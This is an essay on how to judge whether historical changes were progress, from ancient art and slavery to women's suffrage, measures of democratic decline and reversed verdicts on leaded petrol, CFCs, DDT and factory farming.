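Many people who call cities a step forward are thinking more of the Parthenon or the *Epic of Gilgamesh* than of health, and might say that a civilisation which produced such things was worth some hardship. Evidence about living conditions doesn't capture the value of these works, and neither do the indices, since Seshat records whether a society had written fiction but not whether any of it was good.

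Not all of this depended on cities. People painted the caves at Lascaux in France around 17,000 years ago, and foragers put up the carved stone pillars of Göbekli Tepe in Turkey thousands of years before Uruk. The Incas ran a large state without writing in the usual sense, keeping their records on knotted cords. A world without cities would have had art, music and probably some monuments, though not cathedrals or libraries.

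Art is valuable partly for its effect on people's lives, which every theory of well-being can recognise. Hedonists count the pleasure of hearing *Gilgamesh*, and many objective-list theorists would add that understanding a great poem makes a life better in itself. Writing also has practical benefits, such as letting doctors share cures, but the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued in 1955 that early writing mainly helped rulers control and exploit people. The tablets from Uruk, with their lists of workers and rations, fit that view reasonably well.

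Philosophers disagree about whether cultural achievements have value beyond what they do for people. In 1903, G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds, one very beautiful and one a heap of filth, and to suppose that nobody could ever see either. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. Henry Sidgwick had argued earlier that beauty is worth producing only because someone might enjoy it. The Lascaux cave paintings are a real example, because they were hidden for thousands of years until 1940. Moore's view implies that they made the world better throughout that time, while Sidgwick's implies that they did so only when people could see them.

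I find Sidgwick's view more plausible. It is hard to imagine Moore's beautiful world without imagining oneself looking at it, so we may prefer it because we picture seeing it, even though the example assumes that nobody does. But this is an argument about how far to trust an intuition, and no evidence about cities could settle it.

It may be easier to agree on which works are good. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume noted that people admired Homer in ancient Athens and Rome and still admired him in eighteenth-century Paris and London, despite great changes in religion and government. When a work pleases people with such different values for so long, the judgment that it is good has something like agreement-based objectivity.

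One weakness of Hume's test is that people tend to like what they have often seen. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting reported that students preferred Impressionist paintings that books had reproduced more often. When he showed less familiar paintings more often during a course, the preference disappeared. Homer's reputation may likewise owe something to centuries of teaching in schools. But in a similar experiment in 2013, Aaron Meskin and colleagues found that the more often students saw paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American artist whom most critics despise, the less they liked them. Repeated viewing had no such effect for paintings by the respected Victorian artist John Everett Millais. This is weak evidence that people's judgements of art respond to quality as well as familiarity, since it comes from a few dozen paintings and students at a few universities.

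People who agree that a work is good could still disagree about how much suffering it justifies. In an early essay on the Greek state, Friedrich Nietzsche argued that great culture requires the slavery of many so that a few can have leisure. Few people today would accept slavery for the sake of culture, even if they admire Greek tragedy as much as Nietzsche did.

If about 20,000 people worked on the Great Pyramid for 20 years, as many archaeologists estimate, it took 400,000 years of labour. Without the pyramid, some of those workers would have been farming or digging canals, and others might have had little to do during the annual flood. Excavations of workers' settlements and graves at Giza suggest that they ate a good deal of meat and that some were treated for broken bones. People could agree on all this and still disagree about whether the pyramid was worth the labour. The workers themselves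 might have had the most useful opinion. They left painted marks with the names of their gangs, including "Friends of Khufu", after the king whose tomb they were building. The name may be a sign of pride, but it doesn't show whether the men would have chosen the work.

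## Moral and political change: when the standard itself is disputed

Many changes that people call steps forward, such as the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the spread of democracy, concern how people treat and govern one another, not just how long they live or what they eat. The gangs who built the Great Pyramid may have been proud of it, but most people today would object to a ruler who put thousands of labourers to work on his own tomb, even if they ate well.

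There are three reasons to think such changes are harder to judge than a drug or a canal:

- People disagree about which direction is an improvement. Almost everyone wants fewer children to die, but not everyone wants religious leaders to have less power.
- The change can alter the values of the people who later judge it. Someone who grew up in a democracy will probably judge it by democratic standards.
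- There is often no measure that is independent of the value in dispute. We can count deaths without a theory of justice, but we can't say how democratic a country is without deciding what democracy requires.

### Which direction is an improvement?

The philosopher Dale Jamieson describes a "naïve conception" of moral progress, in which progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one or when right acts become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this conception works well only if people share a fixed idea of what makes acts right. If the people of a country became happier but lied more, a utilitarian, who judges by overall happiness, might call the change progress, while someone who thinks honesty is a duty whatever its effects might call it decline.

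Jamieson suggests starting from clear cases instead. Any plausible standard should count the abolition of slavery and war as progress, along with less poverty and class privilege, more liberty, more power for marginalised groups, and respect for animals and nature. Utilitarians, virtue ethicists and people who base morality on duties can all explain what is good about these changes. The convergence argument for health works the same way.

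Jamieson concedes that the list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. A society that admires warriors or strict hierarchy will score badly on it almost by definition. But some items are more open to this objection than others. A warrior might believe that a world without war would be worse because nobody could show great courage. It is much harder to find enslaved people who thought slavery was good for them, and their opinion matters most because they knew what it was like.

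People sometimes disagree about direction because they have different kinds of moral change in mind. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell list nine types of moral progress, including better moral concepts, better reasoning, better motivation and better compliance with valid norms. Two others are proper moralisation (recognising that something is a moral matter) and proper demoralisation (ceasing to condemn something harmless).

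The treatment of animals shows why it helps to judge attitudes and behaviour separately. More people in Western countries now think that animals' interests matter, yet most still eat meat from factory farms. Someone who says that attitudes to animals have improved and someone who says that behaviour has not can therefore both be right.

The list doesn't resolve deeper disagreements, because applying words such as "valid" and "proper" requires a standard. Someone who thinks homosexuality is wrong would call its growing acceptance improper demoralisation. The list also gives no weights, so we can't use it to judge whether better beliefs about animals make up for more suffering on farms.

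### Is the standard only a European one?

Critics of the idea of progress often object that its standards are Eurocentric, meaning that they judge everyone by European values and history. The charge clearly fits Hegel, who thought world history was the gradual development of freedom. In his account, freedom began with what he called the "Oriental despotism" of China, India and Persia, advanced through Greece and Rome, and reached its final stage in the German world, where it was complete in Prussia, the state he lived in.

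The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how colonial powers used such rankings to justify ruling supposedly backward peoples. In *Eurocentrism* (1989), Samir Amin criticised Enlightenment thinkers for treating all major innovations as European and capitalist democracy as the ideal system for everyone, and for tending to blame poor countries' poverty on features of those countries. Aníbal Quijano argued that Europe was built with the unpaid labour of Indigenous, Black and mixed-race people in the Americas, and with their silver, crops and knowledge of mining and farming.

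One can accept Quijano's argument without rejecting European values. Suppose a historian credits European institutions with making Europeans richer. If some of that wealth came from forced labour in the colonies, the historian has misjudged what the institutions caused and left out the harm to the people who were forced to work. Someone with conventional European values should want to correct both mistakes.

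The objection to the values themselves is harder to defend. An idea can come from Europe and still be right. People who condemn colonial rule or call its end an improvement also need a standard, such as the principle that nobody should conquer and exploit others. And many of the fiercest opponents of slavery were Africans and their descendants who had experienced it.

Amy Allen tries to keep the aim of improving people's lives while dropping the assumption that modern Europe is ahead. She recommends "unlearning", in which people examine how their own history has shaped what they find obvious. This is good advice for anyone who ranks whole civilisations. But people also need a way to tell a prejudice from an insight, because the same process might lead them to give up their opposition to slavery.

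Catherine Lu doubts that people need stories of progress to act morally. She thinks tragic stories can make the powerful aware that they are vulnerable and remind the oppressed that no tyrant is indestructible. She may be right about which stories are useful, but a story of progress can be true even if it doesn't help people act morally.

### When a change shapes its own judges

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks that what we call moral progress is only "moral conversion", because people approve of the values they hold. If one society abolished slavery and another introduced it, most citizens of both might think a century later that their ancestors had been wrong. Because they would approve of the change whichever way it went, their approval is poor evidence that it was good.

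Prinz allows that abolition could be an improvement in a non-moral sense, for example if it increased well-being or made society more stable. But the moral and non-moral senses are hard to separate here, because much of what makes slavery wrong is the harm it does to the well-being of enslaved people. Someone who grants that abolition greatly improved their lives has therefore granted much of the moral case.

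Sen's rule that a change should be better by both the earlier and the later values offers some protection against conversion, but we have to ask whose earlier values count. Slaveholders mostly opposed abolition. Enslaved people had been running away and rebelling for as long as slavery existed, so they already valued freedom. Abolition was an improvement by both their earlier and their later values.

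Thomas Nagel (2023) distinguishes two kinds of moral progress. In the first, people recognise reasons that existed all along. Nagel's examples include the end of slavery, because anyone can understand that pain is bad and that reasons apply to other people as much as to oneself. In the second, the reasons become available only as institutions and ideas develop. Nagel thinks people in feudal societies could not have grasped the case for freedom of religion or expression, because it depends on modern ideas about the individual and the state.

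If Nagel is right about feudal societies, we can't use their members' values to confirm that religious freedom was an improvement. But he may underestimate what those people could understand. Even without a theory of the liberal state, a medieval heretic facing execution could probably see a reason for the authorities to leave heretics alone. It is also hard to tell which kind of progress a change is, and people who approve of a change will be tempted to think that the reasons for it always existed.

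Changes in living conditions can also influence the people who judge them, since people who have more may expect more. But with living conditions, we can also check how many of each generation's children survived, whatever people think of their lives.

### Solving problems instead of approaching a goal

Philip Kitcher tries to avoid needing a fixed standard by describing progress as "progress from" a problem, not progress to a goal. He thinks morality began as a way for small groups of early humans to repair what he calls altruism failures, in which people ignored the wishes of others in their group. Rules that made people consider one another helped the groups cooperate and survive.

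In Kitcher's account, there may be a moral problem whenever a person or group resents a situation. To find out whether there is one, we imagine a conversation among everyone the situation affects, in which they all know the relevant facts and sympathise with one another. A solution is justified if all of them would endorse it. For example, if women resent being unable to vote, we ask what women and men would agree on in such a conversation. We don't need to know what a perfect society would look like.

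Resentment alone can't settle much about whether a change was a step forward, since slaveholders resented abolition. The verdict therefore depends mostly on the imagined conversation, which contains substantial value judgements. An aristocrat who thinks peasants' complaints don't matter, for example, would reject its requirement that everyone be heard with sympathy. Nobody can actually hold the conversation, so two people who disagree about a change can each imagine it ending in their favour.

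Elizabeth Anderson is more interested in how people have changed their minds. She argues that power makes people morally blind and that good arguments are rarely enough to change this. Social movements can be more effective, because protest and sometimes violent resistance force the powerful to listen to people they would rather ignore. Her main examples are the British campaign against slavery and the American civil rights movement. Kwame Anthony Appiah also thinks argument has limits. He found that many people thought the slave trade and Chinese footbinding were wrong long before either ended, and that shame and concern for national honour finally moved them to act.

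Movements are an unreliable guide because people have also marched, organised and made sacrifices for terrible causes, so a successful protest shows only that its supporters were determined. Anderson's account is more useful as a test of how a society reached its new opinion. If people changed their minds after hearing from those who had suffered under a practice, the new opinion deserves more trust than if the authorities had first silenced the people who had suffered. Historians can investigate which of these happened, but they can't investigate Kitcher's conversation.

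### Does growing agreement show that liberal values are true?

Michael Huemer defends moral realism, the belief in value-independent truths. He notes that torture, war, slavery, capital punishment and colonialism have all declined over recent centuries. He thinks the best explanation for this broad and consistent shift is that people have been discovering that certain liberal values are true, including the equal moral status of all people.

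How much the shift supports realism depends on how likely it would have been anyway:

odds of realism after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the shift if realism is true / chance of the shift if it is false)

Suppose we start by thinking there is a 30% chance that realism is true. If the shift was twice as likely to happen with realism true as with it false, we should raise our estimate to about 46%. If it was equally likely either way, we should stay at 30%.

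The shift has several other possible explanations. Buchanan and Powell argue that people become more inclusive when they are comfortable and secure. They point out that British society was growing richer and safer during the campaign against the slave trade, and that the press was spreading. Powerful liberal countries have also promoted their values abroad, so the world's countries did not reach the same opinions independently. A realist can reply that comfort helps people to see moral truths. That is possible, so the link between comfort and liberal values fits both views and gives us little reason to prefer either.

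We can judge whether abolition was progress without settling the dispute over moral realism. *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress* (Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2016) presents the law scholar Richard Posner as an example of those who reject realism and conclude that moral progress is "in the eye of the beholder". Others argue that relativism must be false because it implies that abolition wasn't progress, when it obviously was. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that both sides oversimplify. Realists and their opponents can both make sense of the claim that abolition was progress, but they disagree about what makes it true.

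### Using welfare to judge moral change

People who can't agree on what moral progress is might still agree on something that usually accompanies it. *A Working Definition of Moral Progress* (Evans, 2017) proposes average welfare, measured by a combination of life satisfaction, emotions and more objective conditions such as access to education. Evans compares this to pain. Philosophers disagree about whether pain is simply a brain state, but they all accept anaesthetics because they agree that certain brain states reliably accompany pain.

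Happier people tend to be more trusting, generous and helpful, and happier countries tend to have less corruption, fewer human rights violations and more social equality. Evans argues that rising welfare should therefore count as a sign of progress under most moral theories, even those under which progress consists of something else. A follower of Kant, for example, cares more about respect for persons than about happiness, but can welcome the fact that happier countries tend to show more of that respect.

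Testing the link between happiness and moral progress requires an independent idea of moral progress, and Evans's evidence is about tolerance, democracy and equality. A person who rejects those values will not be persuaded by finding more of them in happier countries. Wealth or good government might also make countries both happier and more tolerant, so making people happier in some other way might not make them more tolerant.

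Average welfare can also rise while a serious wrong gets worse. Suppose a society has 90 free people with a welfare of 7 each and 10 enslaved people with a welfare of 2 each, for an average of 6.5. If the free people force the enslaved people to work harder, raising their own welfare to 8 and lowering that of the enslaved people to 1, the average rises to 7.3. Evans replies that this is very unlikely in practice, because it is hard to raise the average much by benefiting people who are already well off, and happier societies tend to have fewer exploitative institutions.

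That is a reasonable defence of the general tendency, but judging a milestone means assessing one particular change. Evans accepts that welfare won't necessarily show whether a specific historical trend was progress. In the United States, for instance, racial and gender equality improved over several decades while happiness, by some measures, stayed about the same.

### Women's suffrage and child deaths

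Women's suffrage in the United States is a good case for seeing what evidence about welfare can add, because the evidence of an effect is unusually clear. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) examines what happened to child deaths when women could vote.

States gave women the vote at different times. Fifteen had granted full suffrage by the end of the First World War, according to Arnsbarger (2023), and the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the rest of the country in 1920. Researchers can therefore compare states where women had just gained the vote with states where they didn't yet have it, much as the water study compared cities that treated their water at different times.

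Miller found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15%, or about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide. He also found that legislators changed how they voted almost immediately and that local spending on public health rose suddenly. The money paid for large campaigns in which health workers taught hygiene door to door. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that hygiene helps prevent, as we would expect if the campaigns were responsible.

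States might have adopted suffrage when reformers were already pressing for better public health. This is less likely to explain the whole effect because legislators' behaviour changed suddenly, and because the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote in states that had not chosen to do so. Another reason for caution is that Anderson, Charles and Rees found little benefit from measures such as sewage treatment and milk standards, although Miller's explanation is about hygiene in the home.

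Other studies have found similar benefits. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) estimated that Black children who grew up entirely under women's suffrage, from birth to age 15, gained about one more year of schooling, compared with a pre-suffrage average of 5.2 years. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) examined 3,167 Brazilian municipalities between 2000 and 2015. Deaths among children under five tended to fall when voters elected a female mayor or when women won at least 20% of the seats in state legislatures and the federal lower house.

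This evidence would matter to someone in 1910 who opposed votes for women because they thought children would suffer. Their disagreement with the suffragists was partly factual, and they were wrong about the facts. Some disputes about the direction of moral change are also partly factual, and better evidence can reduce them.

But saving children's lives is not the main reason for letting women vote. If Miller had found that child deaths rose by 8%, most people would have concluded that governments needed better health policies, not that women should lose the vote. Nobody expects men to justify their right to vote by its effect on children. If a governor had paid for the same hygiene campaigns without letting women vote, child deaths would presumably have fallen just as much, but women would still have had no say in how they were governed.

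The results for Black families show the same gap. Arnsbarger notes that racial barriers kept many women from voting even after the Nineteenth Amendment. A Black mother whom officials turned away from the polls might have seen her children get more schooling because white women could vote, but she would still have had a legitimate complaint.

### Has democracy declined?

Democracy researchers have a more basic measurement problem than Miller did, because they have to decide what to count. The best-known scores rely heavily on expert judgement. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks thousands of experts about matters such as vote buying and press censorship in the countries they know, and combines their answers into a score for each country. Average scores have fallen modestly since about 2010, and many people believe democracy is declining worldwide.

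Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in indicators that require less judgement:

| Indicator | Trend |
| --- | --- |
| How often the ruling party loses an election | rose from 1980 to 2000, roughly flat since |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | slightly lower in recent years |
| Whether several parties can compete (0 to 1) | rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
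| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | falling since about 2008 |

Apart from the jailing of journalists, little here suggests a global decline. Little and Meng argue that the experts may have become stricter or more pessimistic, perhaps because the media now report more on threats to democracy. In their model:

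change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

If scores fall by 0.03 and the experts have become stricter by the same amount, democracy has not changed. Little and Meng accept that leaders might be weakening democracy in subtler ways. But leaders usually ban parties or control the press to stay in power, so Little and Meng would then expect ruling parties to be losing less often, which is not the case.

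That argument is less conclusive than it looks, because how often ruling parties lose also depends on how unhappy voters are with them. Suppose they would lose a third of fair elections in a normal decade and 45% in a decade when voters are unusually unhappy. If manipulation lowers that 45% to a third, elections have become less fair, but ruling parties still lose as often as they did in the normal decade.

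Members of the V-Dem project defend their scores in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the line between objective and subjective indicators is blurred. In one of the datasets that Little and Meng use, two people coding the same election agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on some questions. An objective rule can also be a bad measure. For example, a rule that counts any country with "democratic" in its official name as a democracy is objective, but it would include North Korea.

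Knutsen and colleagues also criticise Little and Meng for combining 12 indicators into one index by simple averaging. Each indicator counts for a twelfth of the total, so a country would lose no more points for taking the vote away from every citizen than for abolishing term limits. In addition, 43% of the yearly country scores are missing at least a quarter of the indicators.

On the charge of pessimism, they report that V-Dem scores clearly fell in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. If experts had become gloomier in general, scores might have fallen everywhere. Experts can also revise their old ratings, but less than 1.4% of them did so for any of the relevant questions, and those who did were not consistently more negative. The evidence from revisions is fairly weak, because an expert whose standards have become stricter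 might apply them to this year's rating without changing the old ones.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) later tested the charge more directly, in a survey experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Half, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before one about their own country. If global pessimism affects local ratings, the question about the world should make those who answered it first more pessimistic about their own country.

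Experts who first thought about global democracy rated their own country's democracy at 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), compared with 0.35 for the others. That difference could easily be chance. Thinking about global democracy first lowered ratings of the quality of local restaurants from 0.71 to 0.63, which is unlikely to be chance. The experts may be more careful about their own subject than about restaurants. But one survey question exposes people to far less pessimism than years of alarming news, so the experiment doesn't rule out a gradual change in standards.

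*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) reaches a conclusion in between. It uses observable indicators to predict the experts' scores and finds that the average level of democracy has stayed the same or declined modestly, and that any decline started later than some indices suggest. Little and Meng (2024) reply to their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* and note that everyone in the debate agrees that democracy is weakening in at least some countries.

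Better data could settle some but not all of this. Knutsen and colleagues point out that we find more decline if democracy includes civil liberties and a free press than if it means only competitive elections. We also find more if we look at changes over ten years instead of one, or include countries that were never very democratic. Whether democracy has declined therefore depends on both definitions and facts. Once people agree on a definition, they can make progress on the facts, as they can with a disputed measure of health.

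### Why people think morals are getting worse

People without data usually rely on their impressions, and impressions of moral change are especially unreliable. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions about whether people's morals were changing, from surveys of Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morals had declined, and they were about as likely to say so in the early surveys as in the late ones. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

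Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at survey questions about only the present, such as whether people try to be helpful or whether the respondent had recently been mugged. If morals had steadily declined, the answers should have worsened too. But among about 4.5 million US respondents between 1965 and 2020, the survey year explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers on average.

This is strong evidence against a steep decline, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Suppose half the respondents answered in 1970 and half in 2010, and the share who thought most people were helpful fell from 50% to 45%. The year would explain only about 0.25% of the variation, because people within each year disagree so much. Many of the questions also measure people's beliefs about others rather than actual behavior. A more objective measure shows improvement, since Americans playing the Prisoner's Dilemma,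 a game in which players can cooperate or betray each other, cooperated more in 2017 than in 1956.

The timing of the supposed decline is also suspicious. In one study, participants rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Time | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
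| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| When the participant was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

On average, participants thought moral decline had begun around the time they were born, so people of different ages dated it to different years. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. As this theory predicts, participants thought the people they knew personally had become kinder. The researchers acknowledge that other causes could produce the same pattern.

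People did notice some specific improvements. For example, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had got better. This suggests that impressions are more reliable when the question is specific. It also shows that everyday kindness is not the same as justice, since people in a slave society can be honest and helpful to their free neighbours.

### The case against treating moral change as less objective

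The best argument against treating moral change as more disputed than changes in living conditions is that people now agree more firmly about slavery than about many questions of welfare. No government openly defends slavery, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has prohibited it since 1948. By contrast, researchers cut the disability weight for blindness by two-thirds in a single revision. People also disagree about whether Indian women gained when canals led them to leave the fields for housework, and whether it is good if irrigation supports more people at the same standard of living.

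The judgement about slavery is also less vulnerable to factual mistakes. The case for water filtration depends on how many deaths it prevented, and researchers at first greatly overestimated the number for infants. Economic historians disagree about how much slavery contributed to economic growth, but hardly anyone's view of whether abolition was a step forward depends on the answer.

People trust the judgement that abolishing slavery was a step forward more than they trust some standard ways of measuring welfare. Enslaved people owned almost nothing, so abolition might count as a loss under the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test if gains are measured by what people could pay. Almost everyone would conclude that the test is wrong. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid £20 million in compensation to slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved,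 which many people now regard as a further injustice.

A defender of the contrast can answer that this compares an easy moral question with hard questions about welfare. A fairer comparison would pair slavery with the death of a child, which people also agree is bad, or disability weights with a moral question that still divides people, such as abortion. People have also agreed about child deaths for much longer, since most free people accepted slavery for much of history. These are good points, but a defender who makes them gives up the general claim that judgements about living conditions are more objective than moral ones. People widely agree on some judgements of each kind and disagree on others.

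If moral realism is true, a moral claim can be objectively true even when nearly everyone disputes it, so agreement isn't the right test. A realist would say that the generations who accepted slavery were mistaken, just as most people were once mistaken about whether the earth moves. But we can't use realism to work out which disputed claims are true. An abolitionist and a slaveholder in 1700 could both have been realists, and both certain they were right.

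## Why verdicts on inventions get reversed

People have been certain about inventions and later changed their minds. In 1925 an executive of the Ethyl Corporation called the company's lead additive for petrol an "apparent gift of God". In 2021 a transport official at the United Nations Environment Programme called leaded petrol "a huge mistake from the start".

A verdict can change because people learn new facts about what an invention did, or because they judge its known effects by different values. To tell which has happened, we can ask whether the earlier judges would have changed their minds had they known what we know. If so, the invention fails by their own standard, and new facts explain the reversal. If not, either the standard has changed or people now consider someone whom the earlier judges ignored. Most of those judges are dead, so we have to rely on the reasons they gave.

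### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a vibration that could damage them. This let carmakers build more powerful engines, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, show that the warnings began before then. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy roads. The Surgeon General asked the manufacturers whether they had considered the danger to the public. Thomas Midgley, one of the discoverers, replied that they had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

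In October 1924 five of the 49 workers at a plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days, and 35 others fell seriously ill. The Surgeon General called a conference for the following May. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that Robert Kehoe, the industry's medical consultant, promised there that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone showed that its exhaust endangered the public.

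A committee of experts then examined 252 men, including drivers, garage workers and factory workers, and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. The drivers had used leaded petrol for only about two years, and the committee examined no children. No one could yet measure small enough amounts of lead to study its wider effects, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018).

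Later researchers found serious harm in children. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that schoolchildren with more lead in their baby teeth had lower IQ scores and more trouble in class. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the damage across the United States. They used blood samples that national surveys took from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For earlier years, back to 1940, they estimated blood lead from the use of leaded petrol, based on how the two were related after 1976. They converted blood lead into lost IQ points using a study that pooled data from several countries.

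They estimate that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015, over half the population, had blood lead in early childhood above the level that then worried doctors. The average loss was 2.6 IQ points across the population and 5.9 points for people born between 1966 and 1970. One person might not notice a loss of 5.9 points, but if everyone in a normally distributed population loses that much, the share scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, rises from about 2.3% to 5.4%. That would be about 650,000 more people among the 20.8 million in that age group.

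These figures include lead from paint and pipes, and the ones for people born before 1976 depend on the projection, so they don't measure the effect of petrol exactly. But McFarland and colleagues describe petrol as the main source of exposure from the 1940s to the late 1980s, and children's blood lead fell sharply as lead came out of petrol. The harm from leaded petrol was almost certainly large.

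Leaded petrol therefore fails Kehoe's own standard, which makes this a reversal by fact. Nobody at the conference argued that smoother engines were worth damaging children's brains. Kehoe's promise may have been worth little, though, and Nriagu thinks he knew this, since the industry paid for most of the research and could always find some uncertainty in it.

Values affected the decision to sell leaded petrol before anyone knew the facts. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought companies should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it, while most public health officials wanted proof of harm before banning it. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official who was also secretly advising the Ethyl Corporation, wrote privately that he could agree with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".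 *Manipulating Science, Manipulating Us* (Rosner, 2026) quotes a 1985 editorial by David Ozonoff, who argued that people in the 1920s already knew enough to have prevented the harm. If he was right, ignorance only partly excuses the decision.

The benefits of leaded petrol also look smaller when we compare it with the alternatives. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes how executives falsely claimed that no alternatives existed. Engineers already knew that adding alcohol to petrol reduced knocking, so drivers could probably have had many of the same benefits without lead.

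The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s mainly because it ruined catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. Refrigerators at the time often used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were much less toxic and did not burn. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated this by inhaling one and blowing out a candle with it.

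*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls the adoption of CFCs "the same error" as adding lead to petrol. That is a little unfair to the people who first welcomed them. Lead was a well-known poison, but nobody in 1930 knew that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃):

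Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the reaction, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly reacted with anything, and for the same reason they lasted long enough to reach the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol.

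This is a clearer reversal by fact than leaded petrol. Midgley's audience wanted a gas that wouldn't hurt people, but CFCs damage the ozone layer, which lets through more ultraviolet light and leads to more skin cancer. The audience was still right that CFCs were safer than ammonia in a kitchen and that refrigerators were useful. Manufacturers later switched to other gases, and people kept using refrigerators.

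### DDT

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1948. Health workers sprayed DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes often rest after biting. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded malaria cases fell from over two million a year in the mid-1940s to 17 in 1963. After the government stopped routine spraying, malaria returned, with hundreds of thousands of cases by the end of the 1960s. This suggests that spraying had prevented many cases, although health workers had also become less thorough at finding and treating patients.

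Farmers sprayed large amounts of DDT on their fields. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson warned that such pesticides were killing wildlife. Scientists later found that DDT breaks down into a substance that thinned the eggshells of birds of prey, so the eggs broke in the nest. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. A 2001 international treaty restricts DDT but allows countries to use it against disease.

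Learning that DDT thinned birds' eggshells probably wouldn't have changed the 1948 Nobel committee's mind about the value of preventing malaria, since thin eggshells don't make children's deaths any less bad. But the damage to birds would have mattered to members who cared about wildlife, though perhaps not to those who cared only about people. So DDT is a mixed case, in which new facts changed the verdict only for people with certain values.

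It helps to judge spraying walls with DDT separately from spraying crops. Wall spraying protected people from malaria and released much less DDT into the environment. Crop spraying also helped mosquitoes become resistant, so even someone who didn't care about birds had a reason to limit it. People who disagree about the value of birds can therefore support much the same policy, though they might still disagree about a malaria programme that badly harmed wildlife.

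### Factory farming

Karnofsky found improvement in most of what he could measure, but he regards factory farming as the clearest case of the world getting worse with industrialisation. He thinks truly brutal, factory-like treatment of animals began in the 1930s and has mostly become worse since. Supporters of factory farming saw it as a success because it made meat and eggs much cheaper.

Today's critics of intensive chicken farming reach a different verdict from its early supporters mainly because they take the birds' welfare into account. Later research has added some facts, such as how often fast-growing chickens have trouble walking, but better information alone would probably not have changed many supporters' minds. People have long known that animals can suffer, and Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Anyone who visited a battery farm in the 1950s could see that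 the hens had no room to spread their wings.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose cheap meat makes one person's year better by 1 unit, while the animals that supply it suffer 5 units. If a unit of animal suffering counts w times as much as a unit of human welfare, then:

overall change = 1 − 5w

Factory farming is a gain if w, the weight given to animal suffering, is below 0.2 and a loss if it is above. Evidence that the animals suffer twice as much as assumed would lower the break-even weight to 0.1. But if w is zero, no evidence about their suffering can change the verdict.

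Supporters sometimes reply that most of these animals would never have existed without the farms. That counts in the farms' favor only if the animals' lives are worth living, as with the extra people whom irrigation supported. The reversal is far from complete, since most people still buy the products.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people so often discover an invention's harms too late. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the same problem more generally and adds that controlling a risk takes legal authority and political support as well as knowledge.

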